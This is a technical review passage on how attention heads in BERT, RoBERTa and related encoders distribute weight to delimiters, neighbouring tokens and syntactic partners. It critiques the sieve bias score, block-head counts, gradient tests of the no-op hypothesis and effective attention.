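In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) studied how much models need maps that vary with the input. They replaced each head's maps with one fixed map, the average over a task's training texts. They left the rest of the model unchanged and trained a small classifier on its output. They tested BERT and two later relatives, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, each in two sizes.

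Holding every head's attention map constant across inputs lowered scores by an average of 8% over six tasks. Doing this for only the half of the heads that depended least on the input made little difference in almost all cases, and sometimes improved BERT-base's scores.

The loss was much larger on CoLA, a GLUE task that asks whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. For RoBERTa-base, the CoLA score (a correlation with human labels) fell from 0.47 to 0.31, while accuracy on film reviews fell only from 0.91 to 0.87. Input-dependent maps seem to matter more when the task is about grammar.

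The upper bound is also uncertain, because misclassified maps can push the estimate below the true share. If the true heterogeneous share were 40%, and the network correctly classified 86% of these maps but also misclassified 5% of all other maps as heterogeneous, the estimate would be 37%. Each map also gets only one label. If a head gives 90% of each token's attention to [SEP] and the other 10% to a grammatically related word, its map is labelled vertical and the grammatical pattern isn't recorded.

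### One score for every role

In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) objected that earlier studies used a different test for each type of head. For instance, Voita and colleagues had called a head local if its largest weight went to an adjacent token at least 90% of the time, and syntactic if it beat a position-based rule by at least 10%. Pande and colleagues wanted one measure for four roles (delimiter, local, syntactic and block), and they allowed a head to have several roles or none.

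For each role and each attending token, they list the tokens that a head with that role should attend to. They call this set the attention sieve:

- Delimiter: [CLS] and every [SEP].
- Local: the token itself and the two tokens on either side.
- Syntactic: the tokens to which a parser, a program that analyses grammar, links the attending token.
- Block: the tokens of the same sentence.

The sieve bias score is the average weight on the tokens in the sieve, divided by the average weight on all tokens. For an attending token $i$, a sieve $S$ and an input of $n$ tokens, it is

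$$\beta_i = \left(\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S}\alpha_{ij}\right) \Big/ \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}\right)$$

Each row of an attention map sums to 1, so the denominator is always $1/n$ and the formula simplifies to

$$\beta_i = \frac{n}{|S|}\,A_i, \qquad A_i = \sum_{j \in S}\alpha_{ij}$$

where $A_i$ is the total attention that the sieve receives. The score therefore states how many times its even share the sieve gets. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1 for every role.

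In the five-token map for "the cat sat", the token "sat" gave 0.05 of its attention to [CLS] and 0.60 to [SEP], so its delimiter score is $\frac{5}{2} \times 0.65 = 1.63$. The score can be at most 2.5, when "sat" gives the delimiters all of its attention, because two of the five tokens are delimiters and an even spread would already give them 40%.

Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2020) used the same ratio a year earlier in *On the Importance of Local Information in Transformer Based Models*, averaging it over tokens and sentences. As they raised the threshold for calling a head local from 1 to 5, fewer heads qualified, but on four of six tasks, more than a quarter of the heads still scored above 3.

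### The test at threshold 3

The 2021 paper adds a statistical test. For each head and role, Pande and colleagues computed a score for each of 1,000 inputs per task. The null hypothesis is that the true mean score is 3 or less. If the sample has mean $\bar\beta$ and standard deviation $s$, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\bar\beta - 3}{s/\sqrt{1000}}$$

The test is one-tailed, so only a mean above 3 counts as evidence against the null hypothesis. A head gets the role if the p-value is below 0.05, which requires $z$ to exceed about 1.64. With a standard deviation of 3, for example, the sample mean has to be at least 3.16.

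They chose 3 because it is the smallest whole number above the mean of all the scores, about 2.8. They also note that only 1.8% of the p-values fell between 0.05 and 0.95, so the test almost always gave a clear answer. But this is weak support for choosing 3, because with 1,000 inputs the mean is precise enough that most other thresholds would probably have given clear answers too.

A second reason for the test was that scores vary widely between inputs, and a few high ones can inflate the average. The test only partly solves this because it still tests the mean. Suppose a head scores 20 on a fifth of the inputs and 1 on the rest. Its mean is 4.8, its standard deviation is 7.6 and $z$ is about 7.5, so it passes easily even though it gives the sieve no more than the even share on 80% of the inputs.

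### Why one study finds 30% and the other 73%

On average across four tasks (QNLI, QQP, MRPC and SST-2), 73.43% of the heads, or about 106 of 144, qualified as delimiter heads. 9.37%, or 13 to 14 heads, had no assigned role.

At a score of 3, $A_i = 3|S|/n$, which is the minimum attention a sieve must receive. In a 128-token input with one [CLS] and two [SEP] tokens, this is 9/128, or about 7%, so a head could give about 93% of its attention to ordinary words and still count as a delimiter head.

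GLUE inputs are usually shorter, which raises the requirement. Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, used 1,800 MNLI pairs of at most 64 tokens, with a median of 34. At that length, three delimiters need 26% of the attention. For an average SST-2 review of 25 tokens and two delimiters, the figure is 24%. The other roles have very different requirements, as the same 34-token pair shows:

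| Role | Tokens in the sieve | Attention needed for a score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | 1 (one related word) | 9% |
| Delimiter | 3 | 26% |
| Local | 5 | 44% |
| Block | 17 (half the input) | 150%, which is impossible |

A head qualifies for the delimiter role with about a quarter of its attention on delimiters, whereas a map that people label vertical has nearly all its weight in one or two columns. This difference probably explains much of the gap between 73% and 30%. Exclusive labels widen the gap, because a map with both a column and a diagonal doesn't count as vertical, although its head may well qualify as a delimiter head.

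In Hassid and colleagues' averaged maps for RoBERTa-base, about 40% of the heads put most of their weight on [CLS], [SEP] or both. The share of heads thus falls from 73% to 40% to 30% as the criterion rises from a quarter of the attention to most of it to nearly all of it. The comparison is rough because the models differ. For example, Pande and colleagues pre-trained their own BERT-base on Wikipedia and a selection of Project Gutenberg books instead of using Google's.

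About 90% of the averaged RoBERTa maps also show a diagonal, far more than the 6% to 25% in the replication by Sun and Marasović (counting mixed maps). Averaging is a likely reason, because related words stand in different positions in different texts. Attention between them therefore spreads over many cells in the average, while attention to a neighbour always falls in the same cells. Hassid and colleagues also count a token's attention to itself as part of the diagonal.

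The two studies of BERT also seem to disagree about fine-tuning, though they could both be right. Pande and colleagues found that the average delimiter score falls in the last four layers during fine-tuning, mainly because [SEP] receives less attention. According to the TOPBOTS post, fine-tuning makes the model rely more on the vertical pattern. The post's SST-2 example has a thicker stripe in the last layers because attention goes to [SEP] and to the punctuation just before it. Punctuation isn't in the delimiter sieve, so attention that moves from [SEP] to a period lowers the delimiter score but leaves the map vertical.

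### Heads with several roles

On average, 70.9% of the syntactic heads were also local, with a range of 42.1% to 88.8% depending on the task. Heads with higher syntactic scores also tended to have higher local scores, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.85 (1 would mean the same ranking). Pande and colleagues' explanation is that grammatically linked words are often close together.

The syntactic score makes it easy to mistake a purely positional head for a syntactic one. In a 34-token input, a head that always gives half its attention to the next token scores $34 \times 0.5 = 17$ on any token whose only grammatical partner is the next token. If one token in five is like this and the partners of all other tokens receive no attention, the head's average score is still 3.4.

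The 2020 paper avoided this problem by leaving tokens within the five-token window out of the syntactic set. With that definition, Pande and colleagues found far fewer syntactic heads than local ones at every threshold. Much of the overlap in the later paper therefore probably arises because syntactically related words are often close together. Heads that link subjects and verbs tend to favour following tokens, while heads that link objects and verbs tend to favour preceding ones, which fits English word order.

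The overlap also means that the upper bound doesn't cover all heads with a grammatical role. If a head tracks grammar through neighbouring words, its map is diagonal, so Kovaleva and colleagues leave it out of the heterogeneous class. They allow for this by speaking of structure "beyond adjacency".

Pande and colleagues also split the four roles into nine narrower ones, such as attention to [CLS] alone or to direct objects. On QNLI, one head in layer 8 had eight of the nine. On three of the four tasks, heads with many roles were most common in layers 6 to 10, while on QQP they were more common in the early layers. In the last three layers, attending to delimiters was often a head's only role. The first layer had few delimiter heads or none. (Pande and colleagues count layers from 0, so these numbers are one higher than theirs.)

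### What counts as a block?

The block role has a problem that the 150% in the table points to. Take an input of two sentences with $a$ and $b$ tokens, so that $n = a + b$, and a head that keeps all attention within each sentence. A token in the first sentence scores $n/a$ and a token in the second scores $n/b$. The average over all tokens is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(a \cdot \frac{n}{a} + b \cdot \frac{n}{b}\right) = 2$$

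The maximum average is 2 no matter how the input is divided, so a perfect block head would fail the test at threshold 3. If the sieve leaves out the three delimiters and the average covers only the words, the maximum is slightly higher, about 2.2 for a 34-token input.

Pande and colleagues nevertheless report block heads on all three of their sentence-pair tasks, without explaining how these heads score above 3 or how they combine the scores of the tokens in an input. A head could pass 3 if its scores were averaged over the shorter sentence alone, since a token in a 10-token question followed by a 30-token answer can score 4. Counting padding (filler that brings inputs to the same length) in $n$ would also raise the maximum, but it would raise the scores for the other roles too, and a head that spreads its attention evenly would score more than the 1 that Pande and colleagues say it should.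 Until this is resolved, their counts of block heads are hard to interpret.

A blog post on *The Heads Hypothesis* (Pande, 2021) places most of these heads in the first layer. This is plausible, since head 1-1, the clearest within-sentence head, is also there. Pascual and colleagues saw the same five patterns as Kovaleva and colleagues in pre-trained BERT. They used gradients to trace what the heads draw from the original input words, and found separate blocks for the two sentences only in the first four layers. This supports the definition in Kovaleva and colleagues' paper, attention within a token's own sentence, over the roughly uniform attention described in their blog post.

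The sieve method and the image classifier give different results for block heads on SST-2, where each input is a single sentence. The sieve method can't identify any, because the sieve is the whole input and every head scores 1, and Pande and colleagues found none. When Sun and Marasović ran the image classifier, it put 38.5% of the SST-2 maps in the block class, compared with 3% to 5% on sentence pairs.

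Neither definition predicts such a jump. If a block means attention within one of two sentences, SST-2 should have no blocks, or at most a few heads whose single square fills the map. If a block means uniform attention over the whole input, the share of blocks should be similar for sentence pairs and single sentences.

The block share on SST-2 is 34.5 points higher than the average for RTE, MRPC and STS-B. About 25 of these points correspond to lower shares for the two classes with columns. Yet Kovaleva and colleagues found that [SEP] gets more weight on SST-2 than on the other tasks, which should make columns more common. The classifier probably treats the shading of a one-sentence map differently. If so, much of the 38.5% block share on SST-2 is poor evidence of how the heads behave. A hand-labelled sample from SST-2 would settle this.

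### Automatic sorting in newer models

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, used convolutional networks to test whether a set of categories matches patterns in attention weights. They worked with Pythia, a family of language models with public training data, and sorted 64-token texts by whether and how the model had memorised them. The networks received the attention weights of all layers, pooled over the heads in each layer, so they classified whole texts, not individual heads.

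Dentan and colleagues reasoned that if a category corresponds to a distinct pattern, a network should learn to recognise it from a modest number of examples. They trained each network on 4,000 examples per class and tested it on 2,000 others. They scored each of 54 possible schemes by the F1 of its worst class. An earlier four-class scheme scored 64.7%, because the networks often confused its categories. A three-class scheme scored 89.0%. Its classes are texts that weren't memorised, texts whose endings the model can mostly predict from the beginning, and texts that it recalls.

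Random guessing is right more often when there are fewer classes, so Dentan and colleagues rescaled the scores from 0% for random guessing to 100% for perfect sorting. On this scale, the three-class scheme scores 83.6% and the best four-class scheme 63.7%. The same method would suit BERT's five patterns. A low F1 for the block class on maps held back for testing would show that the maps with that label don't share one recognisable shape, which can't be seen from the overall score of 0.86.

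In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) trained a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of an image, on 72 million unlabeled attention maps. The maps came from StarCoder2, a family of models for writing computer code, and the input was Java code cut to 256 tokens. They divided each map into squares of 32 by 32 cells and hid half of the squares for the network to reconstruct.

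This worked only after they replaced the attention weights with their logarithms. A few tokens receive most of the attention in any head, so their weights dominate on the original scale. The dark columns in BERT's maps dominate in the same way, and a logarithmic scale might reveal a second pattern in some maps that look purely vertical.

To find recurring shapes, Katzy and colleagues used the trained network to turn each map into a list of 512 numbers. They reduced each list to eight numbers, grouped similar maps separately for each head, and then inspected examples from the groups. Each head had about 110,000 maps, from 11 tasks such as predicting a variable name, a closing bracket or the end of a line.

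Several of the maps have shapes familiar from BERT, namely diagonals, vertical lines, or both. Others have square-like shapes crossed by strong diagonals, at different sizes and frequencies. Katzy and colleagues believe these square-like shapes were previously undocumented and don't equate them with BERT's blocks. When the input was random tokens, the squares disappeared and few clear shapes remained, though one map still had a recognisable diagonal. Katzy and colleagues suggest that squares may be a sign that a head is doing meaningful computation.

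The study groups maps separately for each head and inspects only examples, so it gives no overall frequency for any pattern. It also covers only code of one fixed length. The autoencoder compares whole maps, so two maps with the same kind of squares at different scales can end up in different groups. Katzy and colleagues call for a more detailed classification of attention patterns and suggest using convolutional networks to look for individual shapes, so that a map could be classified as a combination of several shapes.

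## How much attention goes to [SEP], [CLS] and punctuation?

In layers 6 to 10 of pre-trained BERT, more than half of all attention goes to [SEP]. An even spread across 128 tokens would give the two [SEP] tokens about 1.6%. Clark and colleagues measured this on 1,000 random Wikipedia segments, each containing two consecutive paragraphs and at most 128 tokens. They used the pre-training format but masked no words.

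### Pre-trained BERT, layer by layer

Heads in BERT's early layers often attend to [CLS], those in the middle layers to [SEP], and those in the deep layers to periods and commas. In many heads, more than half of the attention goes to these tokens. Attention to [SEP] becomes high in layer 5.

The punctuation figures are harder to judge than the [SEP] and [CLS] figures because the number of periods and commas varies. If a 128-token segment has 12 of them, their even share is 9%, and a head that gives them half its attention gives them about 5 times that share. A head that gives [SEP] half its attention gives it 32 times its even share.

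The averages also don't show how attention to [SEP] varies between attending tokens. [SEP] tokens direct over 90% of their attention to [SEP], but a segment has only two of them, so this adds less than 1.5 percentage points to the average. The variation matters more in heads that track grammatical relations. Clark and colleagues ignored [CLS] and [SEP] when they tested whether a head's most-attended word was the right one, but they note that this made little difference to most heads' accuracy. In an accurate head, a word that has the grammatical relation must therefore usually attend more to its partner than to [SEP]. If such a head still has a high average for [SEP], that attention comes mainly from other words.

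Clark and colleagues found a similar pattern in the uncased version of BERT, which ignores capitalization. They concluded that attention to special tokens has a systematic cause and isn't an accident of one training run. Two runs are a small sample, but later measurements on other models support their conclusion.

### Fine-tuned BERT and the normalised sum

The shift from [CLS] in earlier layers to [SEP] in later ones also appears in fine-tuned models. Kovaleva and colleagues found it on all seven of their GLUE tasks. Their score for a token $j$ is the sum of its column in the attention map, divided by the number of tokens $n$:

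$$c_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}$$

This is the average weight that token $j$ receives. In the five-token map for "the cat sat", the [SEP] column adds up to 2.10, so [SEP] scores 2.10 / 5 = 0.42, while "the" scores 0.09. Without the division, longer inputs would tend to produce higher scores because each column would have more weights to add up.

If an input has several tokens of the same type, such as three nouns, Kovaleva and colleagues keep only the highest score. They skip inputs that lack the type and average over the rest. This suits their search for stripes on nouns, verbs, pronouns and negation words. The scores for these words were negligible compared with those for [CLS] and [SEP].

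However, keeping only the maximum understates the attention to a large class of words. If ten nouns each receive 5% of the attention, they get half of it together, but the score for nouns is 0.05. The result therefore means that no single noun or verb gets nearly as much attention as a delimiter, though nouns or verbs could still get a lot in total.

The same rule explains why [SEP] looks stronger on SST-2, the film-review task, than on the other six. Kovaleva and colleagues attribute the difference to SST-2 inputs having one [SEP] instead of two. If a head gives 60% of its attention to [SEP], the score is 0.60 when there is one [SEP], but the maximum is 0.30 when two share the attention equally. SST-2 inputs are also shorter, which raises each token's even share. The higher score is therefore poor evidence that BERT attends more to [SEP] when it classifies film reviews.

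### What [CLS] attends to in the last layer

Attention from [CLS] in layer 12 is especially interesting because the output layer predicts from the final [CLS] vector. Kovaleva and colleagues found that [CLS] attends most to [SEP] on MRPC, SST-2, QQP and MNLI, and most to punctuation on STS-B, RTE and QNLI. The punctuation result is less certain because it comes from inspecting attention maps by eye.

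This result and the very broad attention from [CLS] that Clark and colleagues measured in the same layer, with an entropy of 3.89 nats, can both hold, because entropy can be high even when one token stands out. If [CLS] gave one token a third of its attention and spread the rest evenly over the other 127, the entropy would be 3.87 nats. The models also differ. Clark and colleagues studied BERT before fine-tuning, and Kovaleva and colleagues found that fine-tuning changes the attention maps most in the last two layers on every task except QQP.

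### How fine-tuning changes the amounts

In the fine-tuned models that Pande and colleagues studied, delimiter heads are common in every layer but the first, and in the last three layers they often have no other role.

The result for the last layers is compatible with Clark and colleagues' finding that deep heads favour periods and commas. Pande and colleagues count only [CLS] and [SEP] as delimiters, and in a typical GLUE input a head needs to give them only about a quarter of its attention to qualify as a delimiter head. Such a head can still attend more to punctuation.

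During fine-tuning, attention to [SEP] fell only in the last four layers. In those layers, attention to [CLS] changed little and the block score rose, so tokens attended more to their own sentence. The scores for all roles hardly changed in the first eight layers.

Pande and colleagues think the fall supports the no-op idea, because once the final layers specialise in a task, their heads have less need for a token that lets them do nothing. This is plausible, but the fall would also occur under other explanations. Each token's attention weights sum to 1, so any extra attention to words must reduce attention to other tokens, and [SEP] had the largest share to begin with.

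Their explanation for the first layer is also hard to reconcile with the no-op idea. They suggest that delimiter heads are rare there because [CLS] and [SEP] only start to accumulate information about the input after that layer. If heads attend to [SEP] to avoid adding anything, [SEP] shouldn't need to contain that information.

### BERT and RoBERTa compared

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT, but its developers trained it on more varied text and dropped next sentence prediction. Bai, Sun and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Does RoBERTa Perform Better than BERT in Continual Learning*, measured attention in both models on MNLI and SST data. They used the same column average $c_j$ as Kovaleva and colleagues, but ranked all tokens instead of choosing token types in advance.

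The top token received over 20% of the attention and the top three together about 60%. If attention were spread evenly, three tokens would receive 8% to 12% of it at the average input lengths given earlier for MNLI and SST-2. In the first several layers of the pre-trained models, the top token was almost always a special token, a period or the second token of the input. The second token is whichever word begins the text, so this last category can include any word.

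Bai and colleagues also measured how much the attending tokens differ in the weight they give to the top token:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{n\,c_j}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\alpha_{ij} - c_j)^2}$$

The result is 0 if every token gives $j$ the same weight and close to 1 if only one token attends to $j$. For [SEP] in the "cat sat" map, it is 0.30. In both models, the measure was mostly small after the first two layers, which they take to mean that all tokens give the top token similar weights, as in a stripe. But the measure shrinks as the input gets longer. In a 40-token input, it would be 0.16 if half the tokens gave $j$ all their attention and the other half gave it none. Small values therefore don't rule out grammatical heads in which only some words attend to [SEP].

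After fine-tuning on 3,000 MNLI examples, the middle layers still gave common tokens high attention, although the attention maps had changed considerably, especially in RoBERTa. Hassid and colleagues also found RoBERTa heads that put most of their weight on delimiters. Because RoBERTa was trained without next sentence prediction, these results show that heavy attention to delimiters doesn't depend on that objective.

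### An apparent exception: program code

Sharma, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT*, reported much lower attention to [CLS] and [SEP] in a BERT they trained from scratch on Java code. The average ranged from 0 to 0.10 across heads, compared with 0 to 0.6 for English. Identifiers, such as variable and class names, received 30% to 45% of the attention in most layers. In the last layer, the code's separators, such as semicolons and braces, received the most.

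Their normalisation explains at most part of the gap. They describe the score as the total attention a marker receives from the other words, divided by the number of times the marker occurs. [CLS] occurs once per input, so the division leaves its score unchanged. If an input has two [SEP] tokens, the division halves the [SEP] score. The English maximum of 0.6 would become 0.3, which is still three times the Java maximum.

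The description also seems to leave out a step. Column totals in an attention map average 1, so if the scores were totals, a maximum of 0.10 would mean that no head gave either marker more than a tenth of its even share. The scores are probably averages per attending token, like the English ones. A score of 0.10 would then be low compared with English, but almost 13 times the even share in a 128-token input.

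Normalisation matters more for the comparison with identifiers. Their 30% to 45% can't be an average per occurrence, because four identifiers with 30% each would already exceed 100%. It must be the total for all identifiers, which are among the most common tokens in code. An invented Java method of 100 tokens shows the effect:

| Token type | Number of tokens | Total attention | Attention per token |
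|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | 35 | 40% | 1.1% |
| [CLS] | 1 | 5% | 5% |

If attention were spread evenly, each token would get 1%. [CLS] gets five times that. The identifiers together get eight times as much attention as [CLS], but there are so many of them that this is barely more than their even share. So the figures don't establish that the model attends preferentially to identifiers over [CLS].

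Saad and Sharma (2023), in *Naturalness of Attention*, reached the opposite conclusion about code. They ran CodeBERT, which has RoBERTa's design, on 5,000 Java and 5,000 Python snippets. Its equivalents of [CLS] and [SEP] received higher average attention than keywords, identifiers or any other type of token. The [CLS] equivalent received the most in layers 2 to 4. Its share then fell until layer 7, while the [SEP] equivalent's share peaked. After layer 7, the [CLS] equivalent's share rose again until layer 10. The earlier shift from the [CLS] equivalent to the [SEP] equivalent resembles the one in English BERT.

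Saad and Sharma present this as a contradiction of the earlier study, but the two studies may differ mainly in what they average. Saad and Sharma appear to average over the individual tokens of each type, as in the last column of the table, so both rankings could come from the same attention maps. The remaining difference is the gap between Java and English in attention to the markers.

Limited training may have contributed to that gap. Sharma and colleagues trained their model for four days on a single GPU, with about 165,000 code records. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in later language models, heavy attention to uninformative tokens develops only after enough training on enough data. The Java model predicted masked tokens with 87% accuracy and next sentences with 95%, but code is repetitive, so these scores don't rule out undertraining.

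The evidence from CodeBERT is inconclusive because the model also learned from natural-language text paired with code, and that text could explain its attention to the markers. A fairer test would be to train the same BERT on Java for longer and track its attention weights.

### Encoders since 2024

ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT trained without next sentence prediction, would be a good test of whether the same amounts recur in a newer encoder. There seems to be no published layer-by-layer measurement of attention to [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation in ModernBERT or in other encoders from 2024 to 2026 trained without that task. The 2026 survey discusses only BERT and RoBERTa in its section on encoder language models. *JTCSE* (2025), a paper on sentence vectors, states that the deeper layers of BERT-like models favour [SEP] or final punctuation over [CLS]. But the quantity it defines is the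 length of the [CLS] vector relative to all the vectors, not an attention weight.

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) reports the closest figure for ModernBERT. It studies Laya, a model built on ModernBERT-large that chooses between answer options by scoring each one from a [MASK] marker placed in front of it. In a version that Khan and colleagues fine-tuned, these markers gave 5.8% of their attention to what the paper calls the closing separator, averaged over all heads and layers. The inputs averaged 101 tokens, so this is about six times what the separator would get if attention were spread evenly.

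That is far below the share of [SEP] in BERT's middle layers, but the comparison is weak because the figure covers only attention from the [MASK] markers and only one of the three separators in the input. Khan and colleagues' categories add up to 99.9%, so [CLS] and the other separators must be counted elsewhere among them. [CLS] is most likely counted under "question", which accounts for 14.9% of the tokens but receives 24.9% of the attention. That share could include heavy attention to [CLS] or a separator.

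ModernBERT also limits where stripes can form, because in 18 of its 28 layers a token can attend only to the 64 tokens on either side of it. This matters little for Laya's short inputs, but in a 1,000-token document most tokens can't attend to [CLS] or the final [SEP] in those layers. A stripe on either marker can therefore span the whole attention map only in the other ten layers.

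## What do gradients show about attention to [SEP]?

Clark and colleagues argued that [SEP] receives so much attention because it holds so little information that attending to it changes almost nothing, rather than because it holds information that other tokens need. They supported this no-op hypothesis with evidence from the attention from [SEP] itself, the behaviour of a grammatical head and a measurement of gradients. The gradients are the most direct evidence about what [SEP] supplies, but they are easy to over-interpret.

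### The rival view: [SEP] as a summary

The rival view is that some heads collect information about a whole segment in the [SEP] vector, and other heads then pass it to the words, much as Vig guessed.

Clark and colleagues object that [SEP] would have to attend broadly over its segment to build such a summary, but over 90% of its attention goes to [SEP] tokens. In a 128-token passage, each of the other tokens therefore gets less than 0.08% on average, about a tenth of what it would get if attention were spread evenly.

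This is good evidence against the rival view, but it doesn't rule it out. If [SEP] attends more broadly in the first few layers, a summary of the segment could form in those layers, and the residual connection would carry it forward. The no-op hypothesis also weakens the argument. If [SEP] has a value vector close to zero, the 90% of its attention that goes to [SEP] tokens adds almost nothing, so the head's output at [SEP] may come mostly from the other 10%. For example, if the value vectors have length 0.05 for [SEP] and 1 for the words, the [SEP] tokens contribute at most 0.045 to the output, and the words up to 0.1. Some information about the segment could reach [SEP] this way, though at most a tenth of what it would get by attending only to words.

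The vector of [SEP] does hold some information in the upper layers. In *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021) trained a simple model for each layer of BERT-base to estimate a sentence's word count from the average of its token vectors, leaving out [CLS]. The rounded estimates were right for 91% of sentences in the first layer and 44% in the last. They then used gradients to score how much each token contributed to the estimate. In the higher layers, [SEP] and the period contributed most. Plots of the vectors also showed that [SEP] and the period still carried traces of their position in the final layers, while "the" and "and" did not.

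However, sentence length is a special case because [SEP] comes last in a one-sentence input, so its position vector already indicates the length without information from other tokens. When Mohebbi and colleagues tested for the tense of the main verb, they found that verb endings such as "##ed" contributed heavily across the layers, which suggests that tense information stays largely with the verbs. Their method also shows only what a trained classifier can extract from BERT's vectors, not whether any head in BERT uses the information in [SEP].

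### Head 8-10 and the no-op hypothesis

In head 8-10, direct objects attend to their verbs. In "I bought fresh strawberries", for example, "strawberries" should attend to "bought". The words "I" and "fresh" aren't direct objects, but their attention has to go somewhere too. Clark and colleagues saw that non-nouns in this head mostly attend to [SEP]. They speculated that a head attends to [SEP] when its usual function doesn't apply.

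This observation comes from example maps, and the head's measured accuracy covers only direct objects. The hypothesis also predicts that nouns in other roles, such as subjects, attend to [SEP] in this head, but Clark and colleagues mention only non-nouns. Their hand-marked newspaper sentences would make it easy to compare how much weight [SEP] gets from direct objects and from all other words.

Even a clear difference would not rule out the rival view that [SEP] holds a useful summary, since words without a verb to attend to might draw on that summary instead. Head 8-10 appears to use [SEP] as a default target, but whether attending to it is a no-op depends on what [SEP] supplies.

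### The gradient test

In masked language modelling, BERT predicts chosen words in a text, and the loss is high when it gives the correct words a low probability. Clark and colleagues calculated the derivative of this loss with respect to each attention weight, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. They compared the sizes of these derivatives, ignoring sign, for [SEP], for periods and commas, and for all other tokens.

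The gradients for [SEP] become very small starting in layer 5, where attention to [SEP] becomes high. Clark and colleagues concluded that attending more or less to [SEP] doesn't substantially change BERT's outputs, and that this supports the no-op hypothesis. In their survey, Rogers and colleagues describe the result as a drop in the importance of [SEP] for prediction, but warn that the functions of the special tokens are not yet well understood.

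This pattern across layers is hard to reconcile with the view that [SEP] provides a useful summary to other tokens. If it did, the loss should be sensitive to attention to [SEP] in the layers where that attention is strongest.

### What the derivative measures

Clark and colleagues don't break the derivative down into its parts, but it follows directly from the formula for a head's output, $o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to $o_i$. It sums up how the rest of the network would respond to a small change in what this head gives token $i$. Since $\alpha_{ij}$ affects the output only by multiplying $v_j$,

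$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = g_i \cdot v_j$$

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive the same expression for a single-head model. More weight on token $j$ would raise the loss if the product is positive and lower it if the product is negative.

The product for [SEP] can be small because its value vector is short, or because that vector is at a right angle to $g_i$, so that adding it moves the output in a direction that doesn't affect the loss. The product can also be small because $g_i$ itself is short, which means that the head's output for token $i$ hardly matters to the predictions.

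Comparing [SEP] with other tokens helps to separate these cases, because $g_i$ is the same for every attended token in a row. If the head's output for "sat" doesn't matter, the derivatives for "cat" and [SEP] are both small. If the averages count all weights equally, any gap between [SEP] and the other tokens within a layer must therefore come from the length or direction of the value vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements of vector lengths suggest that length explains a large part of the gap.

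### The effect of the sum-to-one rule

The derivative describes what happens if one weight changes while the others stay the same. A real head can't do this, because any weight that [SEP] gains must come from other tokens in the row. Moving a small weight $\varepsilon$ from token $k$ to [SEP] changes the loss by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon\, g_i \cdot (v_{\text{SEP}} - v_k)$$

This can be large even if the derivative for [SEP] is almost zero. Take these invented vectors with two coordinates:

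| Quantity | Value | Product with $g_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| $g_i$ | (1, −2) | – |
| $v_{\text{SEP}}$ | (0.05, 0.02) | 0.01 |
| $v_k$ | (1, −1) | 3 |

Based only on the derivative for [SEP], which is 0.01, an extra weight of 0.1 on [SEP] would raise the loss by 0.001. But if that weight comes from token $k$, whose derivative is 3, the loss changes by 0.1 × (0.01 − 3), or about −0.3. Almost all of this improvement comes from adding less of $v_k$.

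According to the no-op hypothesis, heads attend to [SEP] because weight placed there doesn't go to tokens whose value vectors would do harm. Clark and colleagues' conclusion that attending more or less to [SEP] makes little difference is therefore too strong. The gradient test supports the narrower claim that [SEP] supplies little that affects the prediction of masked words, but the weight on [SEP] may still matter a great deal.

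The effect of moving attention weight away from [SEP] depends on which tokens receive it instead. If their value vectors cancel out or are at right angles to $g_i$, the effect is small. Guan and colleagues' experiment suggests that it can be large, since spreading the attention of vertical heads evenly did far more damage than removing the heads' output.

Derivatives with respect to the scores, the numbers that go into the softmax, would take the sum-to-one rule into account. When one score changes, the softmax adjusts the whole row. Agarwal and colleagues give the formula, which in the present symbols is

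$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} = \alpha_{ij}\Big(g_i \cdot v_j - \sum_l \alpha_{il}\, g_i \cdot v_l\Big)$$

The sum is the attention-weighted average of the products in the row, so the derivative depends on how token $j$'s product compares with those of the other tokens. Suppose the row in the example contains only [SEP], with a weight of 0.8, and token $k$, with a weight of 0.2. The average is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.608, and the derivative for the score of [SEP] is 0.8 × (0.01 − 0.608), or about −0.48. Its magnitude is about 48 times that of the derivative for the weight of [SEP], which is 0.01.

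The score derivative can also mislead when [SEP] already has nearly all the weight. At a weight of 0.99, the same calculation gives only −0.03, because a small change in the score barely changes the attention weights. A head that relies completely on [SEP] as a default could look as if it didn't need [SEP].

### Effective attention

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) found a similar result without using a loss. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, they examined which part of an attention map affects a head's output. A value vector in BERT-base has 64 coordinates, so in a passage of more than 64 tokens, some value vectors must be linear combinations of others. Infinitely many sets of weights then produce exactly the same output. For a 128-token passage, a row of weights can vary in at least 64 independent directions without changing the output, or 63 if the row must still sum to 1.

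Brunner and colleagues removed the part of each attention map that the value vectors cancel out and called the remainder effective attention. They used the same Wikipedia passages as Clark and colleagues. In effective attention, the peaks for [SEP] in the middle layers and for punctuation between layers 10 and 12 disappeared. Brunner and colleagues concluded that the [SEP] peak is irrelevant to computing the output in the middle layers.

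Brunner and colleagues' definition of effective attention leaves out the rule that attention weights must sum to one, so that conclusion has the same problem as the one from gradients. If [SEP] had a value vector of exactly zero, its effective attention and the derivative of that attention would always be zero. But moving its weight to "cat" would still change the head's output. Brunner and colleagues considered a definition that includes the rule but found it unclear how to interpret the result. Effective attention is further evidence that [SEP] supplies little, but it can't establish that the weight on [SEP] is irrelevant.

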